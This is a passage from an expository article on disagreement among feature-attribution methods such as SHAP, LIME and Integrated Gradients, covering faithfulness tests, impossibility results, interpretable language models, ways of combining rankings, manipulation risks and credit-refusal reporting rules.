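| Min-max | minimum | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |

The "truth" in this test is only one way to read the model, so these figures don't show that SHAP made errors. Coefficient times value measures each feature from zero, while SHAP measures it from a reference. For the lender's applicant, coefficient times value gives 25, 6 and −1, and the exact SHAP values are 5, 0 and 4. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.5, so even exact SHAP values would get a mediocre score.

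Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend their standard as the only decomposition that the model uses. But as the lender's formula showed, moving a feature's zero point changes the decomposition's terms without changing the predictions. In their experiments, scaling moved the zero point and so changed the "true" scores, though it hardly changed the models' accuracy.

Spambase, a collection of emails described mainly by word frequencies, suggests how much this matters. SHAP's correlation with the standard was 0.244 with standardised features, 0.883 with min-max scaling and 0.967 with robust scaling. We would expect this pattern if SHAP's reference was close to the median email. Most words are missing from most emails, so the median and the minimum are usually both zero, while the mean is higher. SHAP would then match the standard when both have the same zero point.

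The same reasoning may explain why scaling mattered for logistic regression but hardly for naive Bayes, a difference the paper leaves unexplained. A feature's true score in naive Bayes is the log of how many times more likely its value is in one class than in the other, and rescaling the feature does not change that ratio. SHAP's average stayed between 0.401 and 0.414 under all three scalings.

The test is still useful if the analyst calculates the true scores as coefficient × (value − reference), using the method's own reference. A low correlation suggests a calculation error or the effect of a setting such as LIME's binning. A high correlation is weaker evidence, because a linear model lacks the interactions found in most models that need explaining.

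### Simulated data with a known process

A ranking can correctly describe what a model relies on and still be misleading about the world. LIME correctly showed that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of posts about religion relied on the word "Posting", but the word's link to the classes was a quirk of the collection. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5 percent overlooked this difference and treated the explanations as evidence about the data.

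To see how often this inference would succeed, they simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases, varying the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of squared terms and interactions. They chose the best model for each dataset from several types, including boosted trees and neural networks. They then compared the model's global SHAP or LIME ranking with the ranking for the formula that generated the outcomes.

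The rankings usually matched the true order well, but in the worst cases SHAP's correlation with it fell to about 0.5. Correlation between features reduced the agreement most. High accuracy was necessary for a good match but didn't guarantee one, because equally good models could rank the features differently. Among ten models of one dataset, all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another.

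Wang and colleagues then asked whether researchers could use agreement among such models to detect a bad ranking. For each dataset, they measured how closely the ten best models' explanations agreed and how often their predictions matched. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated, across datasets, with correctly identifying the order of the features or the direction of their effects.

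| Models agree on | SHAP, order | SHAP, direction | LIME, order | LIME, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.792 | 0.326 | 0.695 | 0.217 |
| Predictions | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.023 | 0.131 |

When several accurate models rank the features alike, the ranking is more likely to match the data. Running a second method on one model can't show whether other accurate models would rank the features differently, because both methods explain the same model.

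Agreement between models can still mislead, because all accurate models may rely on a suppressor variable, which improves predictions without being related to the outcome. Correlated features may also account for part of the 0.792, since they lower both agreement and accuracy. Agreement might therefore be less informative among datasets whose features are about equally correlated.

The simulation also tests the models more than it tests SHAP. The "true" ranking comes from applying SHAP to the generating formula, so any bias in SHAP affects both rankings. If SHAP understated the importance of features that act through interactions, it would do so for both the model and the formula, and the two rankings could still match perfectly.

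### Removing features and retraining

For a real model with no known formula, researchers usually test a ranking by removing features. In a deletion test, they replace the top k features and measure how far the output changes. In a sufficiency test, they keep only the top k and measure how much of the output remains.

The two tests can favour different rankings, and so can different values of k. For the earlier function f = x1·x2 + 0.6·x3, with every feature equal to 1 and a reference of 0, leave-one-out ranks x1 and x2 above x3, while Shapley values rank x3 first. Because x1 and x2 are tied in both rankings, the table places x1 ahead of x2.

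| Test | Leave-one-out order (x1, x2, x3) | Shapley order (x3, x1, x2) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output, top feature removed | 1.0 | 0.6 | Leave-one-out |
| Fall in output, top two removed | 1.0 | 1.6 | Shapley |
| Output left, only top feature kept | 0 | 0.6 | Shapley |
| Output left, only top two kept | 1.0 | 0.6 | Leave-one-out |

Each ranking does better on two of the four tests, although both sets of scores are exact. Leave-one-out computes its scores by removing one feature at a time, so no other method can beat it on a deletion test with k = 1 and the same reference. The result is weak evidence about which ranking is better for any other purpose.

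Deletion can also give the model cases unlike its training data, a problem that retraining avoids. In a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues describe, researchers remove the top-ranked features, here image pixels, from the data and train a new model on what is left. This takes a lot of computation, and the new model may learn different patterns from the model that the ranking describes.

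A correct ranking can therefore fail the test. If the data hold income in both euros and dollars, removing the column the model relies on doesn't reduce accuracy after retraining, as with leave-one-covariate-out. A ranking that wrongly put savings first would do better if no other column held the same information. Retraining tests whether a ranking finds information that the rest of the data can't replace. This may interest a scientist choosing what to measure, but it doesn't describe the lender's existing model.

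### When the tests disagree

Barr and colleagues compared three ways of scoring explanations on one synthetic and four public datasets:

- **Prediction gap (PGI):** add a little random noise to the top k features and record the average change in the prediction.
- **Ablation:** alter the features one after another, from most to least important, and track how quickly the model's performance falls.
- **Bottleneck distance:** measure how far a set of explanations lies from the other sets, using the shape of the data they form.

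They first checked the tests on explanations whose quality they controlled. They used the true scores of a logistic regression as explanations and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong cases. Every test should have shown a steady decline in quality, but only ablation did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half of the explanations were wrong, and PGI did not change steadily.

PGI may have failed because it defines importance differently from the true scores in this check, which were coefficients times values. Adding the same amount of noise to any feature of a logistic regression moves the log-odds in proportion to the feature's coefficient, whatever its value. PGI therefore gives high scores to rankings by coefficient, and an explanation taken from another case can still score well if it puts the features with large coefficients near the top.

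They then used the three tests to rank explanations from DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, each with four references, along with random scores. The tests agreed little on which explanations were most faithful. PGI's ranking also changed with k. For a neural network on Spambase, one reference for Integrated Gradients ranked highest when k was at most 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third above that. With one kind of noise, PGI ranked random scores above one of the real explanations. A test should at least rank real explanations above random scores before anyone uses it to choose a method.

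Chan, Kong and Liang, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, also found that widely used tests rank explanations differently. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the tests all aim to measure accuracy about the model but define it differently. On this account, more careful measurement can resolve a dispute about how to approximate an agreed set of comparison cases, but not one about which cases should be used to judge faithfulness. The four-row table above is an example of the second kind of dispute, since its numbers contain no measurement error.

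### What a score can reveal about nearby changes

Another way to judge a ranking is to ask whether it answers the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider questions about small changes, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

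- **Complete:** the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Together, these properties require the score of a feature that acts alone to equal the feature's function at the applicant's value minus the function's average over the reference. The score therefore depends on how the model behaves at the reference, which may be far from the applicant. The table shows three models that use only income, for an applicant who earns €50,000 and a reference of €30,000.

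| Model | Output at €30,000 | Output at €50,000 | Effect of a small raise at €50,000 | Income's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | up | +5 |
| B | 10 | 15 | down | +5 |
| C | 20 | 15 | up | −5 |

Model B's output peaks at an income below €50,000 and is falling at €50,000. Income has the same score as in model A, although a raise from that level has the opposite effect. Models A and C can behave identically around €50,000, yet income's scores in the two models have opposite signs.

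The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, it constructs a model that has both, by continuing the function in straight lines outside the neighbourhood until the average over the reference comes out right. Now take any rule that looks only at the scores and guesses "up" or "down". Let its specificity be its lowest chance of being right over all the "up" models, and its sensitivity the same for the "down" models. The theorem states that

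specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The result holds only if the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood and the type of model is flexible enough to contain the constructed examples. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, unlike linear models.

Later papers describe the theorem too loosely. Sarpong and Commey present it as showing that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a worst-case result about one kind of question. It doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates its own quantity, or that SHAP is wrong about most trained models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts its own impossibility result, which is for simple functions, with the earlier theorem, which it describes as purely negative. But Bilodeau and colleagues also use simple counterexamples, and they prove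 that another approach works.

#### How often the problem arises

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. Under certain conditions on the reference, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from that of the slope 25 to 50 percent of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied each feature by up to 10 percent of its range and asked whether increasing it raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing on the images.

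The results for the first question partly reflect the experiment's rule for using the scores, which was to predict an increase when a feature's score was above a threshold. Even in a linear model, a feature that raises the output has a negative SHAP score for anyone whose value for that feature is below average. If values fall above and below the average equally often, the sign of the score matches the direction of the effect only half the time. Someone who knew the model was linear could recover the coefficient exactly by dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

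This may also explain why Integrated Gradients usually did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the signs always match. The experiment shows the risk of reading a positive score as "increase this feature", a common mistake, but it doesn't test SHAP as a way of dividing up a prediction.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby cases. To check whether the output moves by more than ε when a feature changes by up to δ, their test tries n random changes and answers yes if any of them has that effect. It never raises a false alarm. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, its chance of detecting a real effect is

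1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect 92 percent of real effects. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, the paper estimates that a detection rate above 90 percent takes about 20,000 runs.

### Models built to have exact scores

Another response is to build a model whose scores need no test because they come directly from how it computes its output. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She recommended using models people can read for high-stakes decisions, and said that on tables with meaningful features such models are often as accurate as black boxes, or nearly so.

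The first part of the argument is strongest against explanations that replace the model with a simpler one, such as LIME's linear approximation. A leave-one-out score measures only what happens after one particular change, and it can be exactly right for any model. The second part depends on the data and is harder to apply to language, where the individual inputs are words and no short formula is accurate.

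In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the approach to language models with Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They require a score to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone intervenes on the model, and they require training to prepare the model for that intervention.

Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before its output that rewrites the model's internal vector as a sum of concepts plus a remainder. More than 33,000 of the concepts have labels, such as a topic or a tone, and about three times as many are unlabelled ones that the model finds during training. The remaining step is linear, so the raw score (logit) of each possible word is an exact sum:

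logit = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

If a concept contributes 2 to the logit of a word, switching it off in this layer lowers the logit by exactly 2, so these built-in scores pass a deletion test by construction.

The extra layer holds only 4 percent of the model's parameters. On average, the model's benchmark performance was within about 10 percent of that of similarly sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models trained over a thousandfold range of compute, the loss in performance from adding the layer did not grow with scale.

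An exact score can still be hard to understand. On average, concepts accounted for 87.6 percent of a logit's magnitude, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could read. A label may also be incomplete. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make its score numerically right but misleading. A language model rated how well each concept's label matched the words the concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

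The guarantee also covers only changes made in the concept layer. To steer the model's writing, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues add a concept's direction in earlier layers, and later layers can then transform it. After the main training run, they tested this on 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the texts from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but text quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). They attribute the lower quality to the lack of such changes in training, and added a steering phase to the next training stage.

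Most of these advantages do not carry over to a ranking of the input words. The paper defines a word's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces it, which is a leave-one-out score, but computes it with Integrated Gradients. The two can differ, as they did for min(x1, x2). Steerling-8B was trained on text with masked words, so the mask is a more natural reference for it than for most language models. But Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model at blends of the mask and the word, which did not occur in training.

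## Choosing, combining and reporting rankings that differ

Faithfulness tests can rule out some rankings, but often two remain, each correct for a different question. The analyst then has to choose one, combine them or report both.

### How practitioners settle a disagreement

Krishna and colleagues followed their interviews with an online study of 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on the COMPAS data. If they thought the two explanations differed, they said which one they would rely on. In 68 percent of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0 percent.

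Participants gave three main reasons for their choices. In 33 percent of cases they thought one method was better in general, because of its theory or because it was newer. In 32 percent one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23 percent they preferred LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Only the second reason requires looking at the explanation, and fitting intuition makes an explanation plausible, not necessarily faithful to the model. One participant noted that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. An analyst who chose the more intuitive list in such a case could miss a fault in the model.

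Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 percent of responses about everyday work relied on arbitrary rules or offered no solution. These responses came from only the 14 people who said they encountered such disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

### Choosing by the question

The reader's question is a better basis for choosing a score. The table lists questions that might arise about a lender's model.

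| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Why did this applicant score lower than a given group? | SHAP with marginal absence and that group as the reference |
| Would a slightly higher income raise this applicant's score? | Change in output when the analyst reruns the model with nearby incomes |
| Which features does the model's accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance on held-out cases |
| Which feature could the lender stop collecting? | Leave-one-covariate-out, which retrains the model |
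| Do scores vary with a characteristic the model doesn't use, such as sex? | Conditional SHAP, with that characteristic added to the features |
| Which features matter in most models the lender might train? | SHAP averaged over retrained models |

Choosing a score this way has no drawback, but it leaves some settings undecided. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using TreeSHAP with marginal absence by default and adding the conditional version when the correlation between columns is meaningful, such as when one column is calculated from another. A report can then include two different rankings without contradiction if it states which question each one answers.

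### Averaging over methods

Some researchers combine the methods' rankings instead of choosing between them. The simplest way is to average each feature's rank across methods. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. One of its measures of agreement is whether cases with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another.

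They tested the combined rankings on eight datasets, using five methods for explaining neural networks. They used the importance scores to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a case's outcome from the five most similar cases and should predict better when the scores are better. The weighted average was no better than the plain average for global rankings. For local rankings, the version based on similar cases matched or beat the plain average on seven of the eight datasets.

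However, treating every feature as equally important gave predictions at least as good as that version's on six of the eight datasets. The paper's formulas also have two problems. The method weights cancel out, leaving the plain average, and the most important feature gets rank 1 and therefore the smallest weight in the nearest-neighbour model. The reported results for the weighted and plain averages differ, so the code must depart from the formulas in at least one respect.

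Even a well-tested averaging method can lose the information in rankings that measure different things. The lender's formula ranks its three features in opposite orders by coefficient and by coefficient times standard deviation, so every feature's average rank is 2 and the combined ranking is a three-way tie. Both original rankings were exact, but the tie doesn't show which feature has the largest effect per unit or per standard deviation.

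Giving more weight to methods that agree can make a combined ranking worse, because similar methods raise one another's weight. Two of the five methods in the AGREE experiments, for example, were versions of SHAP. Averaging makes more sense for repeated runs of one method with the same settings, where the differences are sampling noise.

### Averaging over retrained models

For a question about the data, an analyst can keep the method fixed and average over models. *The Attribution Impossibility*, which proved that no complete ranking can be faithful to every model when equally good models order two features differently, proposes a procedure called DASH:

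1. Train at least 25 models with different random seeds.
2. Compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model.
3. Average these values over the models.
4. For each pair of features, divide the average gap between them by its standard error, and report a tie if the result is below 1.96.

According to the paper, 25 models bring the rate at which features change order below 1 percent. This can't hold for every pair, because the number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. The paper gives the minimum as

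M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true average gap between the two features and σ is the standard deviation of the gap from model to model. If the gaps are normally distributed, the constant 2.71 corresponds to a 5 percent chance that the average puts the features in the wrong order. A gap of half a standard deviation needs 11 models, and a gap of a tenth needs 271. With 25 models, the chance of a wrong order falls below 1 percent only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations. Features with exactly equal importance never separate, which is why DASH needs ties.

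A stable average ranking can also differ from the ranking in any one model. With 25 models, a pair just passes the test for a difference when its average gap is 0.39 standard deviations. Under the same assumption, about 35 percent of individual models would rank the two features in the opposite order. The test is also not corrected for the number of pairs. With 30 features there are 435 pairs, and if all the features were equally important, about 22 pairs would appear to differ by chance.

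DASH is therefore more useful to a scientist than to a borrower who has been refused a loan. A refusal notice has to describe the model the lender used, and an average over 25 models would mostly describe models that played no part in the decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that when income and debt-to-income ratio are highly correlated, the main reason in the notice can depend on the random seed. That may be true, but the seed also determines which model the lender uses, and so which model the notice has to describe.

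A lender could avoid this mismatch by basing its decisions on the average of the 25 models. If it explains the raw score with a single reference, the applicant's SHAP values for the combined model are exactly the average of the separate models' signed SHAP values. However, the lender would have to run and maintain a larger model.

### Withholding an explanation

Another option is to give no single explanation when models disagree. Thackshanaramana B suggests basing this decision on R(x), the score for agreement across models. The analyst reports the explanation if R(x) is above 0.7, calls it tentative if R(x) is between 0.5 and 0.7, and presents no single explanation as definitive if R(x) is below 0.5. In an example based on COMPAS, a defendant's R(x) is 0.38, so the case goes to a person for review.

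Thackshanaramana B describes R(x) as a heuristic without statistical guarantees and warns that the thresholds may not suit other settings. Computing R(x) also requires several models that make the same prediction, although a team may already have these from model selection.

An explanation with a low R(x) can still be correct about the model in use, so a low value would be a poor reason to withhold it from the defendant. The threshold could instead trigger a warning that the reasons depend on the choice of model.

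### Training a model so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead of the explanation. They trained neural networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × disagreement between two methods

The two methods were the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and the measure of disagreement combined Pearson and Spearman correlations. A larger λ puts more emphasis on agreement.

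They tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On the California housing data, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87 to 96 percent on new cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which took no part in the training, rose from 56 to 79 percent, a large improvement given that chance alone gives 50 percent. On a dataset of electricity prices, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, and on all three datasets the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

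Schwarzschild and colleagues then checked whether the methods agreed only because their scores had become meaningless. They added random features to the data and counted how often one appeared in the top five. When they replaced ordinary training with training for agreement, the rate fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1 to less than 1 percent for SmoothGrad on bank marketing data. The training therefore didn't make the explanations worse at ignoring noise, but the test doesn't measure whether the useful features were in the right order.

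The networks also became closer to linear as λ increased, but this doesn't explain the agreement, because a standard penalty on large weights made other networks similarly close to linear with almost no gain in agreement. This fits the algebra, since the gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank features differently even in a perfectly linear model. They would agree more often if some coefficients were much larger than others, so the training may favour models that rely mainly on a few features.

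Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not in itself make a model easier to interpret. It does make the choice of explanation method less important, and each explanation may be faithful to the new model. But because training directly rewarded agreement, the agreement is no longer evidence that a ranking is right.

### When someone benefits from one ranking

All these remedies assume that the analyst wants an accurate ranking. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, consider a company that prefers a ranking that suits its interests. Without changing the model or the data, the company can switch methods, adjust a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gives the desired result.

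Rerunning an explanation method can be a very effective way to get a preferred ranking. Suppose a lender wants to name income as the main reason for a refusal, and income ranks first in one SHAP run out of ten. After 22 runs, the lender has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one such result. Publishing the random seed would let an auditor reproduce that result but would not reveal the other 21 runs.

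Goethals and colleagues use hypothetical scenarios to describe several motives for choosing one explanation over another. A bank might hide its reliance on a demographic characteristic, or a manufacturer might shift the blame for an accident. A company could also give applicants it doesn't want explanations that are hard to act on, such as a need for a much higher income, while telling others about small changes they could make. These explanations need not be false.

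Someone who can change the model has even more freedom. Slack and colleagues, cited by Goethals and colleagues, built models that discriminated on real cases while their LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. Sarpong and Commey explain that such a model behaves differently on the unrealistic cases that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Comparing these two methods might not expose the deception, because both rely on such cases.

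#### Why an audit may miss it

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily an auditor could detect selective reporting of counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have reversed a decision. It defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's true criterion.

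In one of their examples, a woman aged 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. The model would have approved her if she had been a man earning €28,000, or if she had been 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first explanation changes two features and the second changes three, so selecting the one with fewer changes reveals the role of gender. Selecting by smallest distance gives the second explanation, whose distance is 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. A lender that chooses between these rules after seeing both explanations can hide the role of gender and still appear to follow a reasonable procedure.

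Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking was hard to detect, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure. Ordinary variation between explanations often affected the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did. They therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect manipulation afterwards. Providers of feature rankings have similar choices to make, such as which reference to use, though the experiments did not cover rankings.

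The provider should therefore fix the method, reference, settings and seed before seeing any results, and use them for every applicant. An auditor can then rerun the procedure on applicants the auditor chooses. Goethals and colleagues also call for independent audits and more use of transparent models in high-stakes decisions. A transparent model can still leave a choice of rankings, as the lender's three-feature formula does by supporting opposite ones. But an outsider can calculate the alternatives.

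### Reasons for a credit refusal

A legal duty can narrow the choice of ranking. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to give specific reasons for refusing credit. According to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), telling an applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

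The official commentary from the CFPB, which requires the reasons to reflect the factors the lender actually considered, adds several points for lenders that use a scoring system:

- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must disclose the actual reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
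- The notice need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable.

The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

These requirements rule out some of the ways practitioners choose explanations. A lender can't drop a reason because it seems unintuitive. It also can't safely rely on conditional SHAP, which may assign importance to a column the model doesn't use. A global ranking by gain or permutation importance doesn't work either, because it is the same for every applicant. A correct explanation of another model is also insufficient, because the commentary states that listing the key factors behind a consumer's credit score does not meet the duty to explain the lender's own decision.

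The lender's formula, f = 0.5·x1 + 3·x2 − 1·x3, illustrates what remains to be decided. Suppose the pass mark is 20, and an applicant earns €30,000, has been in the job for five years and has made 12 recent credit applications. The score is 15 + 15 − 12 = 18, so the lender refuses the loan. As before, the averages for all applicants are €40,000, two years and five applications. Suppose the averages for applicants near the pass mark are €44,000, two years and eight applications.

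| Compared with | Income | Years in job | Applications | Reasons, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +15 | +15 | −12 | applications |
| All applicants | −5 | +9 | −7 | applications, income |
| Applicants near the pass mark | −7 | +9 | −4 | income, applications |

The last two rows use the comparison groups from the commentary. For a formula that adds up points, the values in each row are also SHAP values with that row's group as the reference. The choice of group changes the order of the reasons, but a notice with room for four would include both. Comparing with zero leaves out income, even though a below-average income lowered the applicant's score by 5 points.

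The sign matters more than the order in this example. Ranking the second row by absolute size would put years in the job first, although it counted in the applicant's favour. A lender that selects reasons from SHAP values should therefore consider only the features that lowered the score.

The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it names. Similarity is easy to check for a formula that adds up points. If the model has interactions, a feature no longer has a separate score to compare with the group's average, so the lender must choose a way to divide the joint effects, and the commentary does not specify one.

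A lender that sends difficult cases to a person must still give reasons for any refusal. If an application falls in a grey area of the scoring system and a person then refuses it, the commentary requires reasons from both the system and the person's assessment. A lender that used R(x) to trigger human review might therefore have more to explain.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use local scores. They illustrate it with a hypothetical credit-risk model.

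| What to state | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and the output explained | Boosted trees; probability of default for one applicant |
| 2. Features, grouping and display | 14 columns |
| 3. Reference | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| 4. Treatment of absent features | Marginal absence |
| 5. Path or sampling design | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Scores add up to the prediction, among others |
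| 7. Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | Exact; no sampling error |
| 8. Sanity check | Similarity below 0.1 to scores from a randomised model |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The sanity check tests whether the scores change when the model no longer contains what it learned. To compute infidelity, the analyst adds noise to the features and takes the mean squared difference between the change in output that the scores imply and the actual change.

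The example doesn't fully meet the checklist. Item 9 requires measures of both faithfulness and stability, but the example gives only infidelity, which measures faithfulness. The statement that there is no sampling error is also too strong. TreeSHAP's calculation is exact for the 1,000 reference cases, but a different sample of 1,000 would give slightly different scores. The report should include how those cases were chosen and whether another sample changes the top features.

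Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, and it covers only scores that divide up a single prediction. A report of a global ranking should also state whether the analyst averaged signed or absolute scores. For a built-in score, it should name the exact quantity, such as total gain or average gain. If the ranking supports a claim about the data, the report should give the number of retrained models and mark features whose order is uncertain as ties. A report that claims two rankings agree should give the measure of agreement used, the number of top features compared and the agreement expected by chance.

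The checklist also has no item for how many rankings the analyst produced before choosing one. Analysts should report this number and whether they fixed the settings in advance. If a lender tried three references and reports the ranking from one, readers need to see the other two rankings.
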